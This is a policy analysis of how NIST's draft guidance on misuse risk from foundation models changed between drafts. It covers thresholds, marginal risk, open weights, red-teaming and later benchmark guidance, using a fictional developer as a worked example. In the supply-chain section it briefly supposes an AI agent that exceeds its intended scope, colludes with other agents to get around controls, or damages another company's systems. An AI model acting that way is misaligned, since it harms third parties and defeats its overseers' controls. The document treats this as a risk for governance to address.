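Schuett and colleagues give the best scientific argument for changing the practice. They objected to letting a risk threshold decide whether a company deploys a model, because estimates of the risk are still unreliable. Larkfield's forecast for L2 was $19 million or $75 million, depending on the baseline. The $30 million threshold falls between these figures, so two careful assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

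The GovAI researchers wanted the institute to keep its thresholds and add capability thresholds, which they defined by what a model can do and which mitigations would then be adequate. Testers can check a capability more reliably than they can estimate a risk. But risk thresholds are closer to what people care about, so the researchers proposed using them mainly to set the capability thresholds.

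For Larkfield, this would mean doing the risk calculation once and then testing against the result. The gang causes losses of $300 million a year and needs 85 hours per attack with the tools already on sale. Added losses reach $30 million when the number of attacks rises by 10%, which happens when an attack takes about 77 hours (85 ÷ 1.1). Before training, Larkfield could commit not to release L2 without adequate safeguards if an uplift study shows that gangs would need fewer than 77 hours per attack with it. The study's estimate was 75 hours, so the commitment would apply.

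The calculation behind the 77 hours is as shaky as before. But Larkfield would have to choose a baseline before it knew the result, and everyone could then see whether the test had crossed the threshold.

The second draft contains half of this idea. The institute links capabilities to mitigations, but it doesn't ask developers to say how much of a capability would require a given mitigation. Larkfield said in its plan that it would restrict access if L2 was "clearly more useful" to gangs than the rival's model, and nothing in the new Practice 2.1 would make it define "clearly". Schuett and colleagues had also offered definitions of five terms, including "thresholds" and "red lines" (capabilities that no safeguard would make acceptable), but the new glossary includes none of them.

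The revised draft still suggests considering risk in light of the organisation's tolerance. The example record under Practice 5.3 still includes the basis for deciding that a deployment's risks were within the organisation's "risk tolerances", a term that replaces the first draft's "risk thresholds". A developer keeping this record would need a risk tolerance, though setting one is no longer among the practices.

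SIIA disliked the old arrangement for a different reason. It called a company's own risk tolerance a subjective benchmark and feared that people would expect risk management to eliminate any possibility of harm. That seems unlikely, since the first draft included an explicit instruction for developers to weigh benefits against risks. Like the GovAI researchers, SIIA did not ask the institute to delete the threshold practice.

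### Advice on delaying and stopping

The first draft had a separate practice for companies about to develop a more dangerous model. The company was to combine the model's estimated capabilities with the probability of theft, and compare the result with its risk tolerance. Suppose Larkfield thought that a stolen L2 would do $200 million of harm a year, and that the chance of theft was one in ten. The expected harm would be $20 million a year. If that was above its threshold for theft, Larkfield was to adjust or halt development until it had reduced the risk. It was also to repeat the exercise before any later decision that might make the model significantly more dangerous.

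Schuett and colleagues noticed that the institute used "risk threshold" for the risk of harm in one place and for the risk of theft in another, although theft is only one of the things that can lead to harm. The institute fixed this in the second draft by removing the comparison.

The second draft kept the advice to halt development if the risk of theft grows. But the condition on building a model that relies on confidentiality, which was part of the objective in the first draft, is now the last of five recommendations under a practice, and the institute says that recommendations may not be appropriate in all cases. The trigger for halting is also weaker, because the first draft told Larkfield to check before it started, whereas the second tells it to act when it becomes aware of a problem.

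The change to Objective 5 affects more companies, since every developer that releases a model has to decide how much access to give. The first draft told developers to widen access, for example by publishing a model's weights, only when they had adequately managed the risk, which meant at least keeping it within their own tolerance. The second draft tells them to base the decision on their safeguards and how well these work. Practice 5.3 used to tell developers to pursue only deployments where they had adequately managed the risk, and now tells them to choose "appropriate deployment strategies". The second draft says a company that can't manage the risk should consider modifying or delaying the deployment, but no longer lists cancelling it as an option.

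The entry on stopping development in the appendix of mitigations also changed. The first draft said that it might be appropriate "not [to] develop the model at all", while the second mentions only delaying it.

The new definition of the margin of safety follows from these changes. In the first draft, the margin was the gap between a model's estimated risk and the developer's risk tolerance, which is closer to the usual meaning in engineering. Once the tolerance was no longer central, the institute needed something else to compare the estimate with, and it chose the risk the model would turn out to pose in the real world. Allowing for that difference is reasonable, but the new margin does not show whether the risk is acceptable.

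Objective 6, on monitoring and responding to misuse, changed the least and kept the same five practices. The institute widened the reporting channels to include the public and suggested that developers keep an internal list of weaknesses in their tests and safeguards.

### Outside scrutiny

In its first draft, the institute told developers to rely on red teams of external experts who were "meaningfully independent" of the company. In the second draft, independence is one of several factors to consider when choosing a team, along with expertise and diversity of perspectives, and the recommendation no longer includes the word "external". The institute did not give a reason for the change, and SIIA did not raise the matter in its letter. A possible explanation is that people who understand both a new model and, say, virology are scarce, and some of the best may work for the developer.

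The second draft also dropped a rule about evidence. Under the first draft, a company that wanted to claim that attackers were unlikely to be able to misuse its model had to show that a well-resourced red team had tried and failed. The second draft still asks the company to evaluate whether such a team can misuse the model, but no longer requires the team to fail before the company can make that claim.

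The red-teaming advice improved in other respects. The institute now asks for a measure of success, the red team's interpretation of the result, and substitute tasks that are at least as easy as the real misuse. It also suggests testing the model with and without safeguards, which helps separate what the model can do from what the safeguards prevent.

The purpose of Practice 7.2 changed. In the first draft, developers were to share details of their risk management so that outsiders could hold them to account, so the recipients had to be independent and free to disclose shortcomings publicly. In the revised draft, developers share the details with one another and with others in the supply chain "to advance the science of AI safety". This may well make the exchanges more useful, since companies will be more candid with people who are not looking for failings. But it does much less to help outsiders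 check whether a company has followed the guidance.

SIIA had objected to the transparency objective because, it said, disclosure could expose companies to lawsuits and guide attackers. It specifically criticised two phrases in Practice 7.1, on public reports, that qualify how much to disclose. Both phrases remain in the revised draft. The institute made its larger concession in the next practice, which SIIA had not singled out.

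### Marginal risk and open models

One recommendation in the first draft, about assessing impact, was already that developers compare the help a model could give malicious people with the help they could get from other tools. NIST did not use the term "marginal risk" for this comparison. The second draft uses marginal risk to define the scope of the whole document.

SIIA asked for this approach and cited a report on open models from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which, like NIST, is part of the Commerce Department. NTIA favoured marginal risk because it would stop the government from restricting open models more tightly than other systems with a similar balance of benefits and risks. TechFreedom (2024) also relied on NTIA's analysis, and noted that the executive order had told the Commerce Department to consult the public about open models through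 NTIA.

Using marginal risk as the measure helps open developers in practice. If gangs can already rent a better model than L1, publishing L1's weights adds little marginal risk. The comparison is fair only if it accounts for the owner's ability to monitor the rented model and close accounts, which no one can do with a downloaded copy.

Commenters wanted different things for open models. TechFreedom asked the institute to at least reissue the guidance and say which practices applied to open models and which to closed ones. The Center for Data Innovation wanted guidelines tailored to each. Schuett and colleagues also wanted open and closed models treated differently, but some of their proposals were stricter. They proposed that developers assess risks more extensively before publishing the weights of a highly capable model, and not publish the weights of any model more capable than those in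 existence.

The institute reissued the guidance but did not sort the practices into those for open models and those for closed ones. It told developers that they could meet the objectives in ways they considered proportionate to the risk, and that their methods might vary with their size and resources. In the appendix of mitigations, it advised developers of open models to set up a way to receive reports of misuse and to work with the platforms that host their models. It also added a suggestion to start with a monitored service, which is close to the GovAI researchers' request that developers consider alternatives to open release.

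The deletions probably helped open developers more than the additions did. SIIA had said that Objective 5 would be extremely difficult for any developer and perhaps impossible for an open one, because the developer of an open model has less control over how people use it. An open developer can meet the new objective. The institute also removed a recommendation under Objective 5 with a warning that publishing weights limits a company's ability to monitor and respond to misuse, though the appendix still says that no one can easily take back published weights.

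### SIIA's request for an "aspirational" label

SIIA wanted technical guidance for every practice. Where none existed, it wanted the institute to call the practice "aspirational" and say when guidance might follow. Legislators had begun to write NIST's guidance into law, as Colorado had done in its AI act, and SIIA was concerned that a company could be legally required to do something that nobody knew how to do.

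In the second draft, the institute oddly removed "aspirational" from the only place it had appeared, changing the definition of an objective from "an aspirational outcome" to "a target outcome". But it admitted more about the state of the science. It told developers to allow for the immaturity of some measurements and added the footnote about objectives that may be hard to achieve. It also now describes the guidelines as "voluntary" in the opening sentence.

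SIIA's proposal would have served its members, but it was also better than the footnote. With labels on individual practices, legislators would have known which ones to leave out of a law, and researchers would have known which ones to work on. Readers of the footnote have to guess which practices those are. A company could have treated a label as permission to ignore the practice, but since the practices are voluntary, it could do that anyway.

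### What happened to the other requests

| Request | Who made it | Is it in the second draft? |
|---|---|---|
| Cover others in the supply chain | SIIA, Schuett and colleagues | Yes. A new section covers eight groups |
| Mention physical security | Schuett and colleagues | Yes, in Practice 2.2 |
| Check forecasts and tests against other evidence | Schuett and colleagues | Mostly. Developers compare test results with what similar models did in the real world |
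| Explain how to estimate risk | Schuett and colleagues | Partly. The main text is brief, and the appendices on chemical, biological and cyber misuse say more |
| Provide technical guidance for each practice | SIIA | Partly. The new appendices deal mainly with identifying, measuring and mitigating risk |
| Follow the life cycle of a model | IAPS | Partly. A diagram matches the old objectives to stages of the life cycle |
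| Recommend safety cases for the most capable models | Schuett and colleagues | Not by name. Developers give evidence that their planned mitigations are adequate |
| Say more exactly which models are in scope | Schuett and colleagues | No. The definition is the same |
| Cover systems of several AI agents | ITIF | No practice deals with them |
| Separate predictable risks from those that depend on context | ITIF | No practice makes this distinction |
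| Include incident reporting | ITIF | Yes, but it was already in the first draft |
| Report near misses | Schuett and colleagues | No. The institute also dropped "hazards" from the title of the reporting practice |

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear and aviation companies already write them. The GovAI researchers wanted any developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to write one and publish a version of it. The second draft calls for some of the same reasoning, but in separate records that each developer can keep private or share.

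The second draft does not settle the more basic question of scope. Schuett and colleagues counted at least 180 published models that met the official definition's size and training criteria, or about 120 without narrow models such as those trained only on biological sequences. They thought that few of these, if any, posed serious risks at the time. A developer must therefore still decide for itself whether its model performs well enough at dangerous tasks to count.

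The second draft still excludes accidents, and MIRI had not asked NIST to cover accidents or misalignment in this document. NIST removed "aid deception and obfuscation" from the introduction's list of misuses. The phrase echoed the part of the 2023 definition about models that evade human control, and it fitted badly in a list of things that malicious people do with a model. The definition still includes that part.

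### Testing the AI Alliance's claim

The AI Alliance announced that NIST had "adopted many of our recommendations" in the second draft but did not name any of them. Its letter, *The AI Alliance Comment on NIST AI 800-1 Initial Public Draft*, opens with the group's support for open innovation and welcomes a Federal Trade Commission statement on open-weight models. The second draft is more favorable to open models than the first, so the claim is plausible as a description of the general direction of the changes.

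It is hard to attribute the changes in the second draft to any one organisation's comments. SIIA and TechFreedom both pressed for marginal risk, and the Center for Data Innovation also wanted the institute to take account of open models. When several organisations ask for the same change, none of them can show that the institute would have written something else without its letter, even if the second draft contains what it asked for.

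The Center for Data Innovation's letter asked for incident reporting, and the second draft tells developers to report misuse to incident databases. The first draft already included this advice, so comparing the letter with only the second draft would wrongly suggest that the request led to a change.

### Why the institute made the changes

In its announcement, NIST listed five main updates, all additions or clarifications: the appendix on evaluation, the two appendices on specific dangers, the emphasis on marginal risk, the support for open models, and the material on the supply chain. The announcement left out the removal of the threshold practice. NIST did not name any commenters or link any change to a particular letter.

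Other things besides the comments influenced the institute between the two drafts. In a national security memorandum in October 2024, the president told the institute to issue guidance on testing and managing the risks of these models. The second draft cites the memorandum and refers to harm to national security as well as public safety. NTIA's report could have led the institute to address marginal risk even without the comment letters, since the two agencies are in the same department. The presidential election also took place in this period, and the institute may have talked privately with companies.

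Closely matching wording is better evidence of a comment's influence, but it can still mislead. The clearest match is the mention of physical security, which Schuett and colleagues had proposed for the same practice. But they had taken the idea from a code of conduct that the G7 governments agreed on in 2023. The institute cites that code elsewhere in the second draft, so it could have found the idea there.

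For the threshold practice, the scientific explanation has good support. The GovAI researchers would not have had to bear the cost of complying, and they identified the same weakness in risk measurement that SIIA did. That weakness also explains why the institute dropped the comparison between predicted risk and risk tolerance, which depends on the same estimates. It does not explain why the revised draft no longer advises companies to consider cancelling a deployment, or why red teams need not come from outside, since neither piece of advice requires a precise estimate of risk. NIST said it revised the draft partly to improve its "usability", and a wish to make the guidance easier for companies to adopt would explain these changes better than a measurement problem.

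## What did the second round of comments still dispute?

The second comment period closed on 15 March 2025. At least five organisations published their letters or a summary of them. All five supported the second draft and asked for changes.

The most detailed requests are in *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which works on pandemics and biological weapons. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC, 2025) approved of the new appendix on chemical and biological misuse and suggested one small addition. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties nonprofit, wrote about independent experts, useful records and users' privacy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025) are mainly about AI agents, systems that carry out many steps by themselves,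 and about learning from misuse after release. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) lists five requests and puts risk thresholds first.

### Who stayed away

No large model developer, trade association or advocate of open models appears to have published a letter in the second round. Several had done so in 2024, including SIIA, TechFreedom, Mozilla (2024) and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024). Some may have commented again privately, since NIST accepted comments by email.

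One likely reason is that the White House was collecting ideas for its AI Action Plan and had set the same deadline. The AI Alliance (2025) sent its comments there on 14 March, arguing that open-source AI is good for the American economy and that the government should prioritize using open models. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, also wrote to the White House. President Trump had already revoked the order behind the NIST guidance, so anyone with time for only one letter had good reason to send it to the White House. Open-model groups also had less to complain about after the second draft.

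The published letters come from people who chose to write and would not have to pay for most of what they asked for. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that a developer could meet their requests at a reasonable cost. The Institute for Security and Technology came closest to including developers, because a working group of 20 people, some from leading AI companies, had contributed to two of the reports its letter drew on. However, the letter gives only the institute's views.

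### Marginal risk and its baseline

None of the five asked NIST to stop using marginal risk as the measure. But two of the Johns Hopkins center's requests show that choosing the baseline is harder than the U.S. AI Safety Institute's advice suggests.

Counting the tools that malicious people already have usually lowers the estimate of marginal risk, but some tools raise it. The Johns Hopkins center pointed to biological AI models, which analyse or design proteins, viruses and the like and are hard for non-experts to use. It wants developers to test whether a general model would help people misuse these specialised ones. Suppose only 200 specialists can operate a design tool, and a chatbot that explains each step would let 5,000 people operate it. The chatbot's marginal risk is then higher because the design tool exists. A developer that treats every existing tool as a substitute would lower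 its risk estimate when it should raise it.

The Johns Hopkins center's other example is the resurrection of extinct pathogens, such as smallpox or old strains of influenza. Information and protocols for this already exist, and the center concluded from this that existing language models are more likely to help with it than with inventing a new virus. A developer could reasonably conclude instead that its model adds almost nothing.

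Researchers could settle much of this disagreement. A model that repeats public information adds little risk if the hard part is finding the protocol, while a model that answers questions at the laboratory bench could add a lot if the hard part is carrying it out. An uplift study with a harmless organism could help show which part is harder. But research cannot settle when to reset the baseline, because that depends on who should be responsible for the cumulative risk from successive models.

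### A developer's own tolerance

The Center for AI Policy asked NIST to recommend that companies decide what level of risk is unacceptable before measuring it. This would restore part of the threshold practice that the institute had removed.

The order matters because a company that already knows its test results can choose a tolerance to fit them. Larkfield, the fictional developer, set its tolerance at $30 million a year in added losses and then found that its preferred release of L2 came to $38 million with the margin of safety. Had it waited for the results, it could have set the tolerance at $40 million and given a plausible reason. Recording the figure before the tests makes that harder, though the Center for AI Policy's request still lets each company choose its own level.

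The figure could arguably vary with the expected benefits, since a model that speeds up vaccine research may justify more risk than one that writes advertisements. But the company and its customers receive most of the benefits, while the victims of the extortion gang bear the losses. Better measurement would narrow the range of Larkfield's estimates, but it would not settle how much loss Larkfield may impose on other people, because that dispute is about values and who bears the losses.

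CDT asked for outside scrutiny rather than thresholds, and praised the institute's guidance on weighing benefits against risks. It said developers should consult independent experts on threat profiles and test design, include them in red teams, and let independent evaluators examine a model before release. It wanted the experts to include social scientists, since they know more than engineers about how criminals behave and how abusive images spread. CDT accepted that some information is too sensitive to share freely, but argued that employees have a strong interest in the outcome of a risk assessment.

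A company could test part of CDT's argument by giving the same model to an internal team and an external one and comparing their findings. Even if the external team found nothing new, some people would still want external testing because they would trust the results more.

The Johns Hopkins center wanted NIST to link safeguards to levels of harm. That requires knowing how much each safeguard helps, so the center proposed adding groups to uplift studies, with some participants using a model with safeguards and others using a model with fewer or none. If 10% of novices completed a task without the model, 30% with an unprotected model and 15% with a protected one, the safeguards would have removed three-quarters of the uplift.

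By the usual statistical conventions, such a study would need about 120 people in each group to detect the drop from 30% to 15%. It would need nearly 700 in each to detect that the protected model still raises success from 10% to 15%, which is what a developer most needs to know before a release. Larkfield's study had 40 people in total. This dispute is about evidence that would be expensive to gather, and a developer would probably have to pay for it.

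### Which biological harms come first

EBRC and the Johns Hopkins center both thought the greatest biological danger may come from specialised design tools, which the guidance largely leaves out, but they disagreed about how NIST should address them. EBRC supported the framework as written and wanted NIST to work with scientists on these tools in a parallel effort. EBRC's *Response to RFI on NIST AISI's Draft Document* (2025), a short summary of its letter, asks for mitigations that would prevent misuse while protecting innovation. The Johns Hopkins center wanted the guidance to cover the largest biological models and to note which recommendations do not suit them.

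Part of the dispute is over what counts as a dual-use foundation model. The Johns Hopkins center said that some biological models already qualify, while EBRC said that the most threatening ones may not. Both can be right, since a large model trained on many kinds of biological data might qualify and a small one that designs a single type of protein would not. The definition requires "broad data" and "a wide range of contexts" without saying how broad or how wide, so NIST could settle this part of the dispute by clarifying those terms.

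The guidance excludes accidents, although one sentence in its biological appendix suggests that organisations consider unintentional harm as well. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) had asked the institute either to cover accidents or to say plainly that it did not and write a second document. The second draft states the exclusion plainly. CDT welcomed this clarity, but the Johns Hopkins center still wanted more about accidents. It argued that most users mean well, so many of the harms will be honest mistakes, such as a model giving a chemist a recipe for a supposedly harmless substance that turns out to be toxic.

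This is a good argument about frequency, but the ranking also depends on severity. Suppose that accidents of this kind killed 100 people a year, and that a deliberately released virus could kill 10 million. If a model raised the yearly chance of a release by one in a million, it would add 10 expected deaths a year, and accidents would be the larger problem. If it raised the chance by one in 10,000, it would add 1,000 expected deaths a year. Incident reports could provide the figure for accidents, but no experiment can show whether a model raises the chance of a release by one in a million or one in 10,000. Some people would also give priority to preventing a pandemic even if the expected deaths were equal, because a pandemic could overwhelm a whole society.

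The Johns Hopkins center also objected to the wording on dangerous laboratory tests. The institute says that organisations "typically find it valuable" to use safe substitutes when they test whether a model helps people make dangerous agents. The center wanted the guidance to recommend that developers not perform the real task with pathogens, because doing so could cause an accident and would leave behind instructions for misuse. It feared that NIST's guidance might lead to more dangerous experiments if developers felt they had to prove a red team's finding was real.

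Larkfield would lose some certainty by following this advice, because a close match to the real task gives the best evidence. Checking that a substitute is equally hard usually means attempting both tasks. Government scientists who already know how hard the real work is could advise on the choice of substitute, which seems much better than asking AI companies to find out. The center has the stronger case here, and no company has published an argument against it.

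EBRC made a single, more modest suggestion, that the institute pair the biological tasks listed in the appendix with methods for evaluating them, or show where no method exists. Identifying the tasks without a method would take little work and would show researchers which tests to develop next.

### Open weights

Open-model groups seem not to have published letters in this round, so the request closest to their concerns came from the Center for AI Policy, which wanted an appendix with examples of deployment strategies at different levels of access and openness. TechFreedom, which has very different views of regulation, had asked for something similar in 2024.

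Objective 6, on monitoring and responding to misuse, shows what such an appendix could include.

| Practice | Model offered as a monitored service | Model with downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor for misuse | The developer can check requests directly | The developer depends on hosting platforms and on reports from others |
| Respond to incidents | Close accounts, add safeguards or withdraw the model | Ask platforms to remove harmful versions; change the next model |
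| Accept reports of misuse | Works | Works |
| Protect outside researchers | Promise not to sue them or close their accounts | Promise not to sue them; they need no account |
| Pay bounties for flaws | Finds flaws that the developer can fix for everyone | Finds flaws that remain in copies people already have |

Open developers can follow every row in some form, but the first two are much weaker for them. The Federation of American Scientists had welcomed the first draft's frank warning about this, but none of the five organisations is on record as asking the institute to restore the warning to Objective 5.

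In its 2024 comments, TechFreedom quoted NTIA's finding that evidence on the marginal risks and benefits of open-weight models was too thin to settle whether restrictions were warranted. Researchers can help by measuring how easily people remove safeguards from a downloaded model and how that model compares with rented ones. But developers cannot recall published weights, so waiting for proof of harm before restricting them risks a mistake that can't be reversed, unlike waiting for proof of benefit before releasing them. People who value wide access will accept more of that risk than people who fear a rare disaster. A rule that requires monitoring would also affect developers unevenly, because it would be a modest expense for a company that already runs a service but could rule out open release altogether.

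### How much to disclose

SIIA had warned in 2024 that publishing details of safeguards could help attackers. No one in the second round wanted companies to publish everything. The commenters mostly wanted the institute to say more clearly who should receive which information.

The Center for AI Policy asked which records developers should share beyond their public transparency reports. CDT asked the institute to explain the purpose of each record, because a document for outsiders needs a different form from one for internal use. It also wanted developers to consult the intended readers, since vague documents often help nobody. For example, Larkfield's engineers need the technical details in its internal list of known weaknesses in L2, while an auditor needs to see that someone fixed the weaknesses, and a customer may only need to know which uses to avoid.

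The Johns Hopkins center agreed that some biological findings should go to a small group, but warned that a shared store of them would attract hostile governments and criminals. It asked for appropriate cybersecurity standards for the information and any platform used to share it. These standards would add some cost, but the request is hard to argue against.

The Institute for Security and Technology wanted a new practice under which developers would study the misuse they caught, the misuse they missed and the reasons safeguards failed, then share the lessons with others in the supply chain. The second draft already advises checking detection systems periodically, so the main additions are the study of failures and the sharing. An explanation of why a safeguard failed is as useful to an attacker as to another developer. A company could test how dangerous a particular document is by giving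 it to one red team and withholding it from another. If both teams did equally well, safety would be a poor reason to keep the document secret. Companies would still fear lawsuits, which raises the question of who should bear the legal costs.

The Center for AI Policy also wanted developers to report security incidents, not just confirmed misuse. The practice on incident reporting covers only misuse, so if a thief copied L2's weights but nobody had yet used them to cause harm, Larkfield could follow the practice and tell no one. Other developers would want to know, because the thief may try them next. The center also asked for companies to promise not to retaliate against employees who raise safety concerns in good faith, which would help when a company prefers to keep such an incident quiet.

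### Responsibility along the supply chain

CDT applauded the new section on cloud providers, hosting platforms and others, but wanted it to go further. It suggested that hosting platforms such as Hugging Face establish norms for documenting how developers manage misuse, as they had for model cards. A platform can influence thousands of developers this way, though the largest companies can avoid its norms by hosting their own models.

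Monitoring along the chain also raised privacy concerns. The institute already tells developers to protect users' privacy while they monitor, but CDT wanted a clearer statement that looking for misuse does not justify indiscriminate access to conversations. It pointed to a technique that shows the developer only anonymous, aggregated information. Larkfield might use this technique to notice a suspicious pattern across dozens of accounts, but it would still have to identify the accounts to close them. Researchers can measure how much misuse a private method misses, but people will disagree about how much privacy they would give up to catch the rest.

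The Institute for Security and Technology wanted to replace NIST's diagram of a model's life cycle, whose stages overlap, with seven distinct stages, so that each measure would belong to a specific stage. Its version separated deployment, application and user interaction, which often involve different companies. The Center for AI Policy thought NIST was right to present the process as iterative. NIST could use both approaches, since overlapping stages describe development more accurately and separate stages make it easier to assign duties.

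Agents make those duties harder to assign. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that they would make liability less clear, because each automated decision weakens the link between what the deployer intended and what happens. Suppose a software company builds an agent on L2, a customer gives it an ordinary task, and it damages another company's systems while carrying out the task. No one misused the model deliberately, so the event falls outside the guidance, and Larkfield, the software company and the customer can each blame the others. The institute also wanted developers to treat a model as a possible insider threat, in case an agent exceeds its intended scope or works with other agents to get around controls. It suggested placing this under the objective on misuse, where it fits badly because no one need have misused the model deliberately.

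In March 2026, organisations responding to a NIST inquiry on securing agents repeatedly asked for agents to have their own identities and limited permissions, and for monitoring that can reverse an agent's actions, according to the Technology Policy Institute (2026). These measures would make it easier to trace the damage to a particular agent, but courts or legislators would still have to decide which of the three companies should pay for it.

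## What became of the NIST draft, and what has the US government published since?

NIST AI 800-1 is still a draft. As of 4 December 2026, more than 20 months after the second comment period closed, NIST had apparently neither published a final version nor announced that it was dropping the work. In March 2026 NIST's web page listing its guidance, *Guidelines* (2024), still showed only the second public draft and an invitation to comment by March 2025. NIST had last updated that page on 17 January 2025, three days before President Trump took office. The last event listed in *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, an entry in the Digital Policy Alert database of regulation, is the close of comments.

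Developers can still choose to follow the draft, but the centre that wrote it has since changed its name twice, and President Trump has revoked the order that called for it.

### From safety institute to industry contact

NIST kept the comment period open for its full two months despite the revocation. But three days after revoking the old order, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which told officials to review what agencies had done under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with his policy of strengthening American dominance in AI. AI 800-1 was an obvious candidate for that review. NIST does not appear to have published the review's conclusions about it.

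The centre now describes its job differently. According to the old page, the U.S. AI Safety Institute produced "risk-based mitigation guidelines" and safety mechanisms for advanced AI. NIST's current page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in the government. The centre helps write guidelines to "measure and improve the security of SI systems" (SI, for super intelligence, is the administration's term for AI) and helps industry develop voluntary standards. The opening description now includes measurement and security and no longer mentions mitigation.

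A NIST (2026) presentation from March listed five focus areas for the centre, then still called CAISI:

- spreading AI through the US economy
- encouraging other countries to adopt American AI
- tracking competition with China
- supporting secure deployment
- protecting American AI from adversaries

Guidance on misuse would fit under secure deployment, but nothing on the list requires it.

The centre is also small, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since then. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems.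 It still publishes guidance on how to test models.

Two former officials also told the news agency that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could be right, because a well-funded centre could still be under pressure about what it publishes.

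A bill from some House Republicans would establish CAISI in law, with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times its present budget, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a report in the Russian business daily Vedomosti. The sponsors hope to pass it before 3 January 2027, when a new Congress with a Democratic majority in the House meets.

### Why NIST finished two companion texts in 2024

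NIST released the first draft of AI 800-1 in July 2024 and published final versions of two related documents the same day. AI 600-1 covers the risks of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. It lists 12 risks, including help with chemical or biological weapons, and suggests about 200 actions for managing them. Special Publication (SP) 800-218A covers how to protect a model's development, for example against tampering with the training data.

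The simplest explanation for why NIST finished the other two texts first is that it started them earlier. It had released drafts of both earlier in 2024, as Akin's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024) noted, and had already collected comments by July. All three texts had the same 270-day deadline. Their different stages in July 2024 are therefore weak evidence of which subject was more mature.

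NIST finalized the companion documents AI 600-1 and SP 800-218A within months, after one public draft each, but AI 800-1 needed a second draft. The companions probably went faster because they built on guidance that people already knew and had commented on. AI 600-1 applies NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework to generative AI, and SP 800-218A extends NIST's earlier advice on secure software. AI 800-1 had no such guidance to build on, so NIST had to work out how a company should estimate the harm from a model that the company had not yet built.

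Thresholds are a weaker explanation for why NIST finished AI 600-1 and SP 800-218A but not AI 800-1. In AI 600-1, NIST suggests that organisations set minimum thresholds for approving a deployment and plan how to halt a system that poses an unacceptable risk. It gives no values, as in the first draft of AI 800-1, so letting companies set their own thresholds did not stop it from finishing a document. SP 800-218A does avoid the need for thresholds, since Larkfield, the fictional developer of the L2 model, could protect its training data without knowing how dangerous L2 was.

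Companies using AI 600-1 can choose the suggested actions that suit them, whereas companies using AI 800-1 have to decide whether a particular model adds too much to the risk of, say, a biological attack.

### What AI 800-2 and 800-3 settle about benchmarks

In January 2026, CAISI released its next guidance, a draft of AI 800-2 on automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that software can run and score. The draft is for technical staff who test models. It gives practices for choosing a benchmark that suits the purpose, running it, and analysing and reporting the results.

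CAISI announced the draft in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which called the practices preliminary and said that consistent ones "are only beginning to emerge". CAISI acknowledged that automated benchmarks cannot serve every purpose, though they are useful when a tester is short of time, money or expertise. It asked commenters which practices were established and which were emerging. SIIA had wanted a similar distinction in AI 800-1, with an "aspirational" label for practices that nobody yet knew how to carry out.

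Larkfield's test of whether L2 can find flaws in snippets of code is an automated benchmark, but its uplift study with 40 volunteers is not. By following AI 800-2, Larkfield could explain the purpose of the snippet test and report it clearly enough for another laboratory to repeat it. Larkfield would still have to decide what score is cause for concern.

AI 800-3, published in February 2026, deals with the statistics, including how to estimate accuracy on the wider population of questions and not just on those in the test. NIST's preferred tool is the generalised linear mixed model, a statistical method that can estimate how able each AI model is and how hard each question is at the same time. In a simple version, where p is the chance of a correct answer:

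log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

A model with an ability of 1 has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question with a difficulty of 1, and an 88% chance with a difficulty of −1. The method treats the test questions' difficulties as a sample from a wider range.

This matters most when testers run each question several times. Suppose Larkfield runs 100 snippets ten times each, and L2 gets the same 80 right every time. If Larkfield treats the 1,000 answers as independent, it will report 80%, give or take 2.5 points. But repeating the same 100 snippets adds no information about other code, so the margin for the wider population is about 8 points. If the threshold were 85%, Larkfield would wrongly conclude from the smaller margin that L2 was clearly below it.

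NIST illustrated the method with results from 22 frontier models on three public benchmarks, which test graduate-level science, difficult reasoning and general knowledge in several languages. The method often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques, but ExecutiveGov pointed out that this depends on the statistical model being correctly specified. Statistical methods also can't correct for a benchmark that asks the wrong questions. If the snippets are unlike the software that criminals attack, even a precise score on them is poor evidence about attacks. Of the texts published since 2025, AI 800-3 comes closest to settling its subject, though that subject is narrow.

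### The criticisms of AI 800-2

CAISI said it did not plan to publish the comments on AI 800-2, so the public record of feedback is smaller than for AI 800-1. In a detailed response, Princeton researchers argued that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient, and that evaluators should treat reliability as a separate objective. The draft is mainly about measuring capabilities, though CAISI noted that many of the practices also apply to other properties. The researchers wanted the final version to go further, noting that NIST's own risk management framework makes "valid and reliable" the foundation for every other quality of a trustworthy system.

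An average score can hide large differences in reliability. Suppose two AI agents each complete 80% of the tasks on a benchmark. The first always completes the same 80 tasks out of 100 and fails the other 20. The second has an 80% chance of completing any task each time it tries. If a company needs one task done correctly on five days in a row, it can find out in advance whether the first agent can do it. The second agent has only a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of succeeding on all five days.

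A low score can understate the misuse risk from an unreliable model. If a model completes a harmful task 20% of the time, an attacker who can try ten times and tell which attempt worked has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Evaluators would learn about both problems by running each task repeatedly and reporting the spread, which takes much less work than building a new benchmark. The request is a good one, and NIST could meet it without restructuring the draft.

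Automated benchmarks in general have another limitation. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies evaluations of agents, told the Associated Press that earlier methods looked only at the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. A tester who does not examine the steps can miss a serious mistake along the way. Automatic scoring saves money partly by skipping those steps, so testers who examine them will save less.

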